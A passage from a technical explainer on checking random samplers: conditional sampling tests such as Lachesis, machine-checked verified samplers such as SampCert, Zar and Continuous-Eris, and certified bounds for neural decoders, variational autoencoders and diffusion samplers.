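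This requires modifying the program's code, so Lachesis is not a black-box test, although it still bases its verdict on samples. It also needs a target distribution whose probabilities it can calculate.

### Estimating one probability by narrowing

Lachesis estimates the probability of a number x by repeatedly narrowing an interval around it. Suppose x is 4 and the first draw is 9, which is 5 away. The program keeps only the numbers within 5 of x and draws again. If it then draws 2, it keeps the numbers from 2 to 6. If it next draws 5, it keeps the numbers from 3 to 5. The run ends when it draws 4.

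Each draw leaves a random share of the remaining probability, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the number of draws before the last one averages ln(1/P(x)). The program repeats the run many times, averages the counts to get λ, and estimates P(x) as e^(−λ). For x = 4 in the example, the true probability is 10.24%, so the average count should be 2.28.

The count grows slowly as items become rarer. An item with a probability of one in a billion has an average count of 20.7. About 9,000 runs, or 200,000 draws, would estimate that probability to within 10% with 95% confidence, if no draw had to be repeated. Ordinary sampling would take about 400 billion draws. Lachesis examines only items that come up in its draws, but a team could in principle use the same method to check a single dangerous value.

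Such a check would depend heavily on subquery consistency. Suppose a crude random number generator produces only multiples of 0.001. The geometric sampler with p = 0.2 can then never return more than 31. But if the modified program rescales the generator's numbers to a narrower range, as is usual, it can return 35 when restricted to values near 35. The method would then report a positive probability for a value that the original program never produces.

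Narrowing is exact only for continuous quantities, so Lachesis adds a random fraction between −½ and ½ to each whole number. If the result falls outside the current interval, Lachesis discards it and draws again. Smoothness matters because a very likely number at the edge of the interval causes many discarded draws.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues define their own tilt to measure this. The tilt at x is the largest value, over all other numbers y, of the probability of y divided by the total probability of the numbers from x up to, but not including, y. If 5 has a probability of 50% and 4 has a probability of 0.01%, the tilt at 4 is at least 5,000. In the geometric example, the tilt is never above 1.25.

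Barbarik2's tilt, the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight in the whole distribution, is unbounded for a geometric distribution because the probabilities keep shrinking towards zero. Lachesis can still test a sampler for this distribution efficiently because neighbouring probabilities are similar.

Lachesis puts its estimates of P(x) into the distance formula that Teq uses. It has one mode with the guarantee in the table and another that defines both closeness and farness by total variation distance.

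### What Lachesis found

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared Lachesis with CubeProbe, an adaptation of the method behind CubeProbeEst, on binomial samplers with 1,000 to 600,000 trials. They set ε = 0.01, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. The results section reports an average speed-up of more than 1,000 times, while the abstract gives "up to 1000×". The published plot compares numbers of draws, not running times. The comparison also favours Lachesis, since binomial distributions are smooth and CubeProbe does not exploit this.

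The team then wrote binomial and Poisson samplers based on the design used in NumPy, a widely used Python library, and made five altered versions of each. All five binomial versions and three of the Poisson versions contained deliberate bugs, mostly wrong constants. The other two Poisson versions had changes that the team considered harmless. Testing each of the 12 programs with 50 parameter settings gave 600 verdicts, of which 596 were as expected. Lachesis rejected the correct binomial sampler once, accepted a buggy one twice and rejected a supposedly harmless Poisson change once.

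That last rejection may not be a mistake. The published code for one of the "harmless" versions adds 10 to each candidate number before a step that accepts most candidates without further checks, so most results would be about 10 too high. The rejection came at a Poisson average of 1,000, where this shift would produce a total variation distance of roughly 0.1. The guarantee allows either verdict at that distance. At larger averages, a shift of 10 changes the distribution less, and Lachesis accepted the program. If this reading is right, those acceptances show how much error a test with η = 0.5 can accept.

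The test needed about 32,000 to 51,000 restricted draws to accept the correct binomial sampler and about a million to accept the correct Poisson sampler. It needed between 6 and 22 million to reject most of the buggy binomial versions. The team tested programs it had written itself, so none of these results certifies NumPy.

### What theory says about the limits

Like Barbarik2, the conditional tests that need the fewest samples choose each restriction after seeing earlier draws. If a test fixed all its restrictions in advance, a laboratory could prepare the whole suite beforehand and run it in parallel. *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, preprint, October 2026) establishes how many more samples such a test needs.

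The table shows how the number of draws grows with the number of items, N, and gives the value of that growth term for N = 2⁷⁰. The actual number of draws also depends on ε and on constants.

| Restrictions | Comparing with a known target | Comparing two unknown distributions |
|---|---|---|
| None | √N: 34 billion | N^(2/3): about 10¹⁴ |
| Fixed in advance | log N: 70 | log N: 70 |
| Chosen along the way | No growth with N | log log N: about 6 |

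Kamath's method builds random sets of items of different sizes, draws from both distributions restricted to each set, and looks for an item whose frequency differs between the two. It takes about log N/ε² draws. The previous method for two unknown distributions needed a number of draws that grew as the twelfth power of log N.

The matching lower bound uses distributions that cover only a random subset of the items, whose size the tester doesn't know. A restriction is informative only if its set contains a few covered items. If it contains none or one, the two distributions look the same, and if it contains very many, each item's small deviation is hard to see. The subset could be any of about log N sizes, so a restriction fixed in advance is informative only about once in log N tries. A tester that can react to its draws avoids these uninformative tries. Kamath notes that, for a known target,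 one opportunity to react is enough to remove the growth with N.

The proofs are new. Kamath discloses that an AI model helped develop the algorithm and the analysis, and he takes full responsibility for their correctness.

These bounds apply when the tester can restrict sampling to any set of items, which few real samplers allow. If the tester can restrict sampling only to intervals, the worst case needs at least about log N/log log N draws, according to Bhattacharyya and colleagues. No known lower bound takes tilt into account. Kamath's test is also guaranteed to accept only when the two distributions are identical, so it may reject a sampler with small errors.

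## Can a sampler be proved correct from its code?

The testers described so far all run the sampler, and any of them can return the wrong verdict. Someone who has the source code can instead try to prove which probabilities the sampler produces. For a very simple sampler, the proof takes a few lines. Researchers have written machine-checked proofs for more complicated samplers, and one company uses some of those samplers in its products.

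### A one-in-three choice from coin flips

Suppose a program must answer "yes" with probability exactly 1/3, and its only source of randomness is a fair coin. No fixed number of flips is enough, because n flips have 2ⁿ equally likely results and 2ⁿ is never divisible by three. The program therefore flips twice and sometimes starts again:

| Flips | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Answers yes |
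| Heads, tails | Answers no |
| Tails, heads | Answers no |
| Tails, tails | Flips twice again |

Let p be the probability that the sampler eventually returns yes. On the first attempt, it returns yes with probability 1/4 and restarts with probability 1/4, after which the probability of a yes is again p. So p = 1/4 + p/4, which gives p = 1/3. It returns no on the first attempt with probability 1/2, so the probability q that it eventually returns no satisfies q = 1/2 + q/4, which gives q = 2/3.

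The chances of stopping on each attempt add up to 1, so the program stops with probability 1. The chance that it is still running after k attempts is (1/4)ᵏ, which is below one in a million after ten attempts. The average number of attempts is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3, because the terms are the chances that the program needs a first attempt, a second, a third and so on.

The program still has no upper limit on the number of attempts, which could be a problem in a control system with a deadline. If engineers made it return "no" after ten failed attempts, the probability of a "yes" would fall short of 1/3 by about one in three million. They would have to prove that this shortfall is acceptable.

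### A coin that lands "yes" with probability e^(−γ)

The same method works for any fraction, but many useful distributions involve powers of e (about 2.718), which are usually irrational. *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning* (Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee, 2022) gives a short program that returns true with probability e^(−γ) for any fraction γ between 0 and 1. The program starts a counter at zero and adds 1 with probability γ, then again with probability γ/2, then γ/3, and so on, stopping the first time it does not add 1. It returns true if the counter is even.

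The counter reaches at least n with probability γⁿ/n!, so it stops at exactly n with probability γⁿ/n! − γⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!. Adding this up over the even values of n gives

1 − γ + γ²/2 − γ³/6 + …,

which is the standard series for e^(−γ). Every choice the program makes has a fraction for its probability, so coin flips are enough. With γ = 1/2 the exact answer is 60.65%. In 100,000 runs the program answered yes 61% of the time and used 2.54 flips per answer on average.

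### Why floating-point noise leaked private data

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics without revealing whether any particular person is in the data. A program meets it by adding random noise to each result. De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, give the basic definition. If databases t and t′ differ by one person, the publishing program M must satisfy

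Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results. Here ε measures the loss of privacy and has nothing to do with the tolerance of a sampler test.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that adds random noise to the number of its patients with a certain mutation before publishing it, and the probability of publishing a number halves with each unit of distance from the true count. The program then publishes the true count a third of the time and each neighbouring number a sixth of the time. No number is more than twice as likely to be published when the true count is 100 as when it is 101, or the reverse, so e^ε is 2.

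Noise of this shape is called Laplace noise. Programmers used to generate it with floating-point numbers, a computer's usual approximations of real numbers. These have gaps between them, so the noise can take only certain values. After the program adds the noise to the true count, the possible results for a count of 100 differ slightly from those for 101. Someone who sees a result that only one count could produce learns which count is true. The inequality fails for that result because its right-hand side is zero.

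De Medeiros and colleagues credit Ilya Mironov with demonstrating this problem in 2012 and cite later attacks that also exploited floating-point numbers. An ordinary histogram of the noise would not have revealed the fault, because the errors are in the last few binary digits.

### SampCert and its use at Amazon

De Medeiros and colleagues avoid these gaps with SampCert, a library written in the proof assistant Lean. Its noise takes only whole-number values, and its calculations use exact fractions. To produce Laplace noise, it draws a size by repeatedly flipping a coin of the e^(−γ) kind, then flips a fair coin for the sign. If the result is "minus zero", it starts again, since zero would otherwise come up twice as often as it should. The central theorem about this sampler is that, for every positive fraction t, it returns each whole number z with probability exactly

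(e^(1/t) − 1)/(e^(1/t) + 1) · e^(−|z|/t).

A second theorem gives the corresponding formula for a Gaussian sampler, which draws Laplace noise and rejects some of it to get the bell-curve shape. The privacy guarantees are separate theorems that start from these formulas. Proving the Gaussian guarantee requires Fourier analysis, which Lean's mathematics library already contained.

Loops complicate such proofs. SampCert treats a loop as the limit of shortened versions that stop after k passes. For the program that returns yes with probability 1/3, the shortened versions return yes with probability 1/4 after one pass, 5/16 after two and 21/64 after three, which approach 1/3. The probabilities in a shortened version don't add up to 1, because some runs have not finished. Rescaling them at every pass would require calculating how likely the loop is to have stopped by then. De Medeiros and colleagues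 instead leave the probabilities unscaled, find the limit for each output, and then prove that the limits add up to 1.

The whole SampCert library has more than 12,000 lines of proof, including a general theory of privacy. In Python, its verified Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation by the algorithm's designers. A sampler in IBM's privacy library was faster when the noise had a small spread, but its running time grew with the spread, while SampCert's stayed constant.

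Part of that speed comes from having proofs. SampCert contains two Laplace sampling algorithms, one faster for narrow noise and the other for wide noise. Because both provably sample from the same distribution, late in the project the team could add code that switches between them, with only superficial changes to the privacy proofs.

Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers in its differential privacy products. It has not deployed SampCert's verified database queries, which would be harder to fit into its highly optimised database.

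### Zar, a compiler that produces verified samplers

Each SampCert theorem covers one sampler, whereas Zar, a compiler built by Bagnall and colleagues, has a single proof that covers every sampler it produces. The user writes a program that makes random choices and may include loops and conditions that the result must satisfy. Zar turns this program into a sampler that uses only fair coin flips and starts again whenever a condition fails.

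To replace a choice with probability n/d, the compiler uses the fewest flips that give at least d possible results. It assigns n of these to one answer and d − n to the other, and the program starts again if it gets any of the rest. For n/d = 1/3, this gives the two-flip program above. Zar also merges duplicate branches, so if every sequence that begins with heads gives the same answer, the program can stop when the first flip is heads. This reduces the average number of flips for a one-in-three choice from 2.67 to 2.

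Bagnall and colleagues proved Zar correct in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. They proved that, given uniformly distributed streams of bits, the share of samples with any given property tends to that property's true probability as the number of samples grows. The theorem applies only to programs that stop with probability 1, have discrete outputs, and state their probabilities as fractions. It does not limit running time or show that the user wrote the program they intended.

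One of the test programs simulates a race in which a tortoise has a random head start of 0 to 9 units and a hare occasionally leaps forward. The average head start was 4.49 over all races, and 6.18 when the program kept only races that lasted at least ten time steps. A diagnostic program does the same kind of calculation, with a symptom in place of the race's length and a disease in place of the head start. The program needs more coin flips when the evidence is unusual. It used an average of 194 per sample with no condition, and 1,377 when the race had to last at least 20 steps.

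The team also drew 100,000 samples from each of several simulated dice and measured the total variation distance between the observed and the correct frequencies. It was 0.004 for six sides, 0.018 for 200 and 0.124 for 10,000. Even a perfect 10,000-sided die would show a distance of about 0.125 from chance alone, because each side comes up only about ten times in 100,000 rolls. The experiment therefore gives no sign of a fault, but it could easily miss a small one, so the case for the 10,000-sided die depends mainly on the theorem.

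Zar took 105 milliseconds to generate 100,000 rolls of a 200-sided die in OCaml, while an unverified C program took 6 milliseconds. In Python, the verified and unverified versions took almost the same time (292 and 290 milliseconds). Bagnall and colleagues also used Zar's Python version in a program that trains a handwritten-digit classifier, where it had a negligible effect on training performance.

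### Exact samplers for continuous distributions

Whole-number noise isn't suitable for everything. Randomised smoothing, for example, assumes ordinary Gaussian noise, which can take any real value. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues, 2026) verifies samplers that produce such values without rounding. Its uniform sampler returns a number between 0 and 1 whose digits haven't been generated yet. Whenever the program needs more precision, the sampler flips a coin for the next binary digit and stores it. A program can find the larger of two such numbers by comparing digits until they differ, which takes two digits on average.

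The proof system Continuous-Eris extends an earlier one called Eris. Both use *error credits*, which are allowances for failure. A proof that starts with a credit of 0.05 shows that the program returns a result without the required property at most 5% of the time. At a random choice, the proof can divide its credit unequally among the outcomes as long as the average stays the same, and an outcome with a full credit of 1 needs no further argument. For instance, to show that a fair four-sided die lands on 1 at most a quarter of the time, a proof starts with a credit of 1/4, gives a full credit to the outcome 1 and gives nothing to the other three.

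Upper limits of this kind can establish exact probabilities. Suppose a proof shows that the one-in-three program answers yes with probability at most 1/3 and no with probability at most 2/3. If the program stops with probability 1, the two probabilities add up to 1, so both limits are exact. But a program that runs forever without answering also satisfies both limits, so we need a separate proof that the program stops with probability 1.

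A number drawn from a continuous distribution can have infinitely many digits, too many to list in a proof. De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues use the fact that a run of k steps can use at most k digits, so their proof needs only finitely many digits for each k. The proof approximates the target's integral with a sum over a fine grid, and an extra credit, which can be as small as needed, covers the difference.

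Using this method, they verified uniform, exponential, Gaussian and Laplace samplers, along with the arithmetic needed to use the results. The Gaussian sampler follows an algorithm that Charles Karney published in 2016, which they believe nobody had formally verified before. They did not machine-check that the samplers stop with probability 1. Karney proved this on paper, so the claim that the distributions are exact currently depends on both a machine-checked proof and a handwritten one.

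A smoothing program would still have to round the exact noise before passing it to a floating-point classifier. But it would round a correct value at a known point, and the resulting error is much easier to analyse than errors from many approximate steps.

### Treating randomness as an input to learning

Zar's proof treats a sampler as a deterministic function of its coin flips, much as engineers can treat a seed as an input. Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues applied a similar idea to learning earlier, in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020). They treat the random draws as an input to the learning program and prove a limit on how often they lead to a bad result.

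One machine-checked result concerns decision stumps, which are classifiers that compare a single number with a threshold. Suppose a patient is ill whenever a reading is at or below some unknown cutoff, and the learner uses the highest reading among the ill patients in its training data as its threshold. The learner will misclassify more than 1% of future patients only if every training example missed a band just below the cutoff that contains 1% of patients. With 299 independent examples, the chance that all of them miss the band is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

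This guarantee covers training, not the random draws of a finished generator. It assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same population as future patients. If a faulty sampler selected the examples, the theorem would still be true but would not apply to the resulting classifier.

### What the proofs take on trust

Everything that must work correctly for a proof to apply, but that the proof does not itself cover, is called the *trusted base*.

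| | SampCert | Zar | Continuous-Eris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random source | Uniform random bytes | Uniform random bits, supplied in the tests by OCaml's pseudorandom generator | Uniform random whole numbers |
| Route to running code | 57 lines of C++, or a translation to Python through another language, Dafny | Coq's automatic translation to OCaml, plus a short driver program | A translation from the research language used in the proofs |
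| Basis of the proof | Lean | Coq and a few added axioms | Rocq and two standard facts about integrals, assumed without a machine-checked proof |

All three also depend on compilers, an operating system and a chip that behave as expected.

The assumption about random bits is never exactly true of a pseudorandom generator. A program that takes all its randomness from a 64-bit seed has at most 2⁶⁴ different runs, and since 2⁶⁴ is not divisible by three, it can't return yes for exactly a third of the seeds. This error is far too small to matter, but a generator with predictable or related outputs could cause serious problems that the proof would not reveal.

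Even a small trusted base can contain a weakness. SampCert's published C++ code requests a random byte from the operating system but doesn't check whether the request succeeded. If it failed, the sampler would use whatever value was already in memory. AWS uses the Python version, but the C++ example shows why engineers need to review the unverified lines with particular care.

The proofs also don't cover running time. If a loop takes more passes to produce larger noise, someone who can time it may be able to infer the size of the noise. The SampCert team lists protection against such timing leaks as future work.

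### Proofs compared with black-box tests

A proof can rule out errors that no practical test would detect. A common way to choose among three items is to divide a random 32-bit number by three and use the remainder. Since 2³² is not divisible by three, the probability of one remainder is too high by about 1.6 in ten billion. A test would need around 10²⁰ draws to detect this reliably, but anyone trying to prove the program exact would find the error immediately. The bias would be harmless in a traffic simulator, but Bagnall and colleagues note that similar biases have undermined cryptographic guarantees.

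A proof also covers every permitted setting of the sampler, whereas a verdict from Barbarik2 applies to one formula. The proof has no error probability δ and doesn't require subquery consistency.

A proof needs the source code, a precise target and an algorithm that reaches that target. The last requirement excludes many of the fast samplers discussed earlier. Barbarik2 rejected wQuicksampler on most problems, so wQuicksampler almost certainly can't be proved close to its target on every problem. Zar could produce a correct replacement, but it handles constraints by retrying until they are met. If only one combination in a trillion satisfied the constraints, each sample would take about a trillion attempts.

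Floating-point samplers are hard to prove correct for a related reason: there is usually no formula for the probabilities they actually produce. For an image generator trained on examples, even the target distribution has no formula, and proofs about diffusion samplers have to rely on assumptions about the network instead.

A proof about source code would also miss a compiler fault like Anthropic's. The SampCert team and Bagnall and colleagues both ran statistical tests on samples from their verified programs. Proofs and tests work well together because a proof can rule out small errors in the algorithm, while a test can find large errors introduced by the compiler, the chip or the random source.

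### Use in safety-critical products

The AWS deployment is the only production use that the papers on SampCert, Zar and Continuous-Eris describe. It protects personal data, and a failure could cause serious harm, but it is not safety-critical in the sense of risking injury or death. The papers document no verified sampler in a medical device, vehicle or aircraft, though such products may exist, since manufacturers may not publish these details.

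The AWS case suggests that a manufacturer could start by replacing only the sampler with a verified version and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The SampCert team explains that samplers were easier to deploy than verified queries because samplers have a simple interface and developers already treat them as separate library components. The same is often true of the noise generator in a smoothing program or the random-choice routine in a scenario generator.

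## What can be certified about a neural generator that has no written target?

Barbarik2, Lachesis and the SampCert proofs all require the target distribution in a form that can be used in a computation or a proof. For a network trained on photographs or recorded drives, the training examples are the only description of the target.

Collecting more examples doesn't solve this. There are 2^24,576 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels per colour channel. At the n^(2/3) rate given earlier for comparing two unknown distributions, a test would need on the order of 2^16,384 draws, while CIFAR-10, a standard collection of such images, contains 60,000.

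Engineers can still establish narrower claims. They can prove that outputs rarely break a stated rule, limit how much error the sampling program adds to the network's own error, or force every output to obey the rule. A generator could meet all three conditions and still produce outputs with the wrong frequencies.

### Bounds for a one-layer decoder

A decoder is a network that turns a latent variable into an output. Dvijotham and colleagues propose a requirement that limits how often a random draw of the latent variable may lead to a bad output, for every ordinary input in a chosen set. A single-layer decoder illustrates how to prove such a limit.

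Suppose the decoder plans how a car passes a pedestrian. It takes the car's speed x, between 10 and 20 metres per second, and two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve. It returns the passing distance in metres:

y = 6 − 0.1x + 0.4z₁ + 0.3z₂

The distance should be at least two metres. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. If both latent variables lie between −2.857 and 2.857, the smallest possible distance at the top speed is 6 − 2 − 0.7 × 2.857, or 2.0 metres. Each variable falls outside that range 0.43% of the time, and at least one does 0.85% of the time. The car therefore passes too close with probability at most 0.85% at any speed in the set.

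That limit is valid but loose, because interval arithmetic allows both variables to take their worst values together. The sum 0.4z₁ + 0.3z₂ also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5. At the top speed the average distance is four metres, so two metres is four standard deviations below average. The true probability is about 0.003%, roughly 270 times lower than the interval method's limit.

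Dvijotham and colleagues extended this second calculation to networks with several layers:

1. They choose a range for each latent variable and work out how far every value inside the network can move while the latent variables stay in range.
2. They use those limits to find a simple linear function, g + ν·z, that is always at least as large as cᵀf(x, z) + d, the expression that becomes positive when an output breaks the rule.
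3. They calculate the probability that the linear function is positive, and add the probability that a latent variable falls outside its range.

The resulting bound is Φ(g/‖ν‖) + Pr[z outside the range], where ‖ν‖ is the length of the vector ν. In the example, g is −2 and ‖ν‖ is 0.5, so the first term is Φ(−4), the exact answer. The second term can be as small as we like, because the example's one-layer decoder is already linear and the range can be very wide. In a deeper network, a wider range shrinks the second term but makes the linear function a worse fit. The program searches for a good compromise. Every setting gives a valid bound, so the proof holds even if the search does poorly.

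The small 2018 experiment used a decoder with three hidden layers of 64 units that had learned to predict cumulative distribution curves, which never fall as the input increases. For each narrow range of inputs, the team computed an upper and a lower limit on the output, each satisfied with at least 99% probability. Both limits generally rose with the input, as they should. This doesn't prove that each sampled curve never falls, because a curve can dip and still stay between two rising limits. The paper shows how to write that stronger requirement by comparing the outputs at two inputs for the same random draw.

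### Larger decoders, along a single line

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) handled networks with nearly 100,000 neurons by restricting the latent variable to a straight line. They asked, among other things, whether a baldness classifier gives the same answer as a head turns. An encoder converts a photograph and its mirror image into two latent points, and the decoder turns the points on the line between them into pictures of the head at intermediate angles.

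Interval arithmetic is of little use here because any box of images that contains both end pictures also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless double face. The ApproxLine method tracks the line itself. Many networks alternate linear layers with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks turn a straight line into a chain of straight segments, each of which has a share of the probability. The number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so ApproxLine replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes.

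In the paper's small worked example, one layer turns a chain of four segments into a chain of six. The program merges five of them into a box that carries 60% of the probability and keeps the sixth, which carries 40%. Every point in the box leads to the right class, but only part of the remaining segment does, so the classifier is right with probability at least 60%. Because the points are spread evenly along that segment, the program can also calculate what share of it leads to the right class, which makes the answer more precise.

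These are guaranteed upper and lower limits, whereas the 2018 method gives only an upper limit on the probability of a violation. But the guarantee applies only to points spread evenly along a line between two chosen images. A deployed generator draws from the whole latent space, and one line covers almost none of it, so ApproxLine's results are better evidence about the classifier than about the generator's ordinary output.

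### Training an autoencoder for certification

Proof methods often fail on networks that were not trained with the proof in mind, so Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, made the limit to be proved part of the training. Their method, CIVET, applies to variational autoencoders. In these models, an encoder turns an input into a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable, the program draws each variable from the bell curve they define, and a decoder computes the output.

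The team wanted to limit the damage from an attacker who alters the input slightly. Each alteration gives different means and standard deviations, so there are infinitely many distributions to consider. CIVET reduces them to one box:

1. It uses interval arithmetic to find the range of means and standard deviations that the encoder could return for any allowed alteration.
2. It finds an interval for each latent variable that is wide enough to catch the draw with the required probability under every one of those bell curves.
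3. It pushes the resulting box through the decoder, again with interval arithmetic, and finds the largest possible error.
4. It adjusts both networks to reduce that error.

In the paper's example, a single latent variable has a mean between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2. The interval from −3.54 to 4.54 contains at least 95% of draws in every case, and coverage is lowest when the mean is 0 or 1 and the standard deviation is 2. With 50 latent variables, each interval must contain its own variable about 99.9% of the time for the box formed by the intervals to contain all 50 together 95% of the time.

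Xu and colleagues tested CIVET on images and on FIRE, a system that predicts how a radio signal from a mobile base station will reach a phone. The FIRE data came from 10,000 measurements taken with an antenna moved around a 10-by-7-metre space. The table compares CIVET with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Results are signal-to-noise ratios in decibels for FIRE (higher is better) and mean squared errors for images (lower is better). Each certified figure holds with 95% probability over the latent draw.

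| Training | FIRE, no attack | FIRE, certified | Digits, no attack | Digits, certified | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.79 | −2.35 | 0.0023 | 0.1426 | 0.0041 | 0.2098 |
| Adversarial | 17.40 | 3.17 | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0043 | 0.0760 |
| CIVET | 15.82 | 13.88 | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0062 | 0.0153 |

The attacker could change FIRE's input by up to 25% of its average amplitude, each pixel of the handwritten digits by up to a tenth of the brightness range, and each CIFAR-10 value by up to 8 levels out of 255. For FIRE, 13.88 decibels means an error with about 4% of the signal's power. The ordinary network's certificate gives no useful guarantee, because at −2.35 decibels the error could be stronger than the signal.

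CIVET lowers accuracy when there is no attack, and it takes more computing. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 45 minutes and CIVET took 296. A faster version of CIVET took 86 minutes and had a certified error of 0.0219, still well below that of the other two methods. Adversarial training held up slightly better than CIVET against some of the actual attacks on images, and an earlier method, which restricts how quickly the network's output can change, had a slightly lower certified error on one of the digit tests.

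Xu and colleagues present the work as a response to the use of autoencoders in safety-critical systems, but the harm they describe from a poor FIRE prediction is less efficient communication. The 95% figure would also be low for a system that could injure someone, because it allows the error to exceed the limit in one use out of 20, and such a system may make many predictions a minute.

Like randomised smoothing, the certificate assumes that the random draws are correct. If a scaling fault doubled the standard deviation of every draw in the one-variable example, the interval would contain only 68% of draws in the worst case instead of 95%.

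### The steps of a diffusion sampler

An autoencoder draws its random numbers once and then computes the output. A diffusion sampler adds fresh noise at many steps, so errors can build up. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives the calculation for one common version of the sampler.

The network estimates the *score*, which is the direction in which the probability of the noisy data rises fastest. If the current value is x and the noise in it has variance t, the score is (D − x)/t, where D is the best guess at the clean value. To reduce the noise variance by h, the sampler computes

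new x = x + h × score + fresh noise with variance h

Suppose x is 3, the noise variance is 4 and the best guess at the clean value is 1. The score is (1 − 3)/4, or −0.5. With h = 1, the sampler moves x to 2.5 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise variance is now 3, and the program repeats the calculation with a new guess.

Some samplers add fresh noise while denoising because the clean value is uncertain, and the added noise keeps the range of possible outputs as wide as it should be. Others add no fresh noise and follow a deterministic path from the starting noise. With exact scores and infinitely small steps, both kinds have the same distribution at every noise level.

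### What the convergence theorems bound

With a perfect network, infinitely many steps and the right starting distribution, the sampler would reproduce the data distribution exactly. Convergence theorems limit how far a real sampler can be from that ideal. Lu divides the error into these parts:

- Starting error: the program starts from pure noise, but the ideal process starts from real data with a great deal of noise added.
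- Step error: the program keeps the score fixed during each step, although it should change continuously.
- Score error: the network's estimate of the score is wrong.

Samplers also usually stop before removing the last of the noise, so the theorems compare their output with a slightly blurred version of the data.

The proofs measure error with relative entropy (also called KL divergence), which is 0 for identical distributions. With this measure, the total error for a whole run is the starting error plus the sum of the average errors at each step. In the example, if the true score is −0.5 but the network returns −0.6, the sampler's next step has mean 2.4 instead of 2.5. The relative entropy between two bell curves with the same variance h is the squared difference between their means divided by 2h, which here is 0.01/2 = 0.005.

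A hundred steps with errors of that size would add up to 0.5. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy, so its upper bound is also 0.5, which is too weak to be useful. If the score errors were ten times smaller, the bound would fall to 0.05.

Extra computing can reduce the step error, but in the standard bound, making this error 1,000 times smaller takes 1,000 times as many steps. Newer samplers do much better. *High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions* (2026) presents a sampler whose number of network calls grows only with the square of the logarithm of the accuracy, so going from an error of one in a thousand to one in a million takes about four times as many calls, ignoring constants. That result measures error by distance moved, not total variation. *Higher-order Diffusion Sampling via Chebyshev Interpolation and Gauss–Seidel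 Iterations* (2026) gives a total variation bound that assumes very little about the data, but it requires the network to estimate accurately both the score and how quickly it changes.

### The assumption about the network

Taking more sampling steps can't remove the error in the network's score estimate. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) observes that earlier sampling guarantees apply only if the network reaches a specified accuracy. Lu's notes also take the network's error as given and don't address how to estimate it from data.

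Most of these theorems require accuracy measured as the squared difference between the estimated and true scores, averaged over noisy versions of real data. Developers can't measure this directly because they don't have the true score. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) explains that training instead compares the network with a random quantity whose average is the score. The training loss is therefore the score error plus the unavoidable scatter of that random quantity. If the loss is 0.90, the scatter might account for all of it or for only 0.80. A second network with a loss of 0.85 would show that the first has an error of at least 0.05, but failing to find a better network doesn't show that the error is small.

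An average can also hide large errors in rare situations, such as scenes with low sun and a pedestrian.

Some theorems make a stronger assumption. *Wasserstein Convergence of ODE-Based Samplers in Decentralized Diffusion Model* (Tang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a deterministic sampler that switches at random between several networks, each trained on part of the data. Its theorem requires every network to be within ε of the correct answer at every input and every noise level down to the stopping point. No finite set of tests can establish this, and a proof by interval arithmetic would cover only a limited region. The theorem's error bound also includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the process.

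Tang and colleagues measure the error by Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square gap between the sampler's outputs and the target's when the two are paired as closely as possible. A small Wasserstein distance doesn't limit how often the sampler breaks a safety rule. Suppose every path in the target passes a pedestrian at 2.01 metres and every generated path passes at 1.99 metres. The Wasserstein distance is only two centimetres, but if the rule requires two metres, the share of violations rises from 0% to 100%, and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

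A safety margin makes such a result usable. If the Wasserstein distance is 2 centimetres, at most 1% of paths can differ from their partners by more than 20 centimetres, since (2/20)² is 0.01. If every target path keeps at least 2.2 metres away, then at most 1% of generated paths come closer than 2 metres. To reduce that limit to one in a million with the same margin, the Wasserstein distance would have to be at most 0.2 millimetres.

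### Why class proportions are the weak point

The standard total variation bound for diffusion samplers has one term for each part of the error:

e^(−T) × √K + (a polynomial in d and T)/N + ε√T

Here T is the length of the noising process, K is the relative entropy between the data and pure noise, d is the number of values in an output, N is the number of steps, and ε is the average score error. Constants are left out. Increasing T reduces the first term but increases the last.

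Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, argue that the last term is often too pessimistic. It comes from comparing entire runs of the sampler, as in the calculation above, but only the final output matters, and later steps can correct an early mistake. They prove that √T can be replaced by √(1 + log(1 + C)), plus a much smaller term, ε²T, where C is the Poincaré constant of the data distribution. C is small when the data form a single compact cluster and very large when they form clusters with almost nothing in between.

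For a simple bell-curve distribution with 3,072 values, each with variance 2, and ε = 0.01, the old factor is about 3.3 and the new one about 1.4. The gain here is modest, but the reasoning behind it also shows which errors survive. If the data consist of well-separated clusters, such as scenes with and without a pedestrian, the better bound applies to any quantity with the same average in every cluster, because errors in it can be corrected within each cluster. It does not apply to the share of outputs in each cluster, because once most of the noise has gone, a scene heading for the wrong cluster cannot easily move to the right one.

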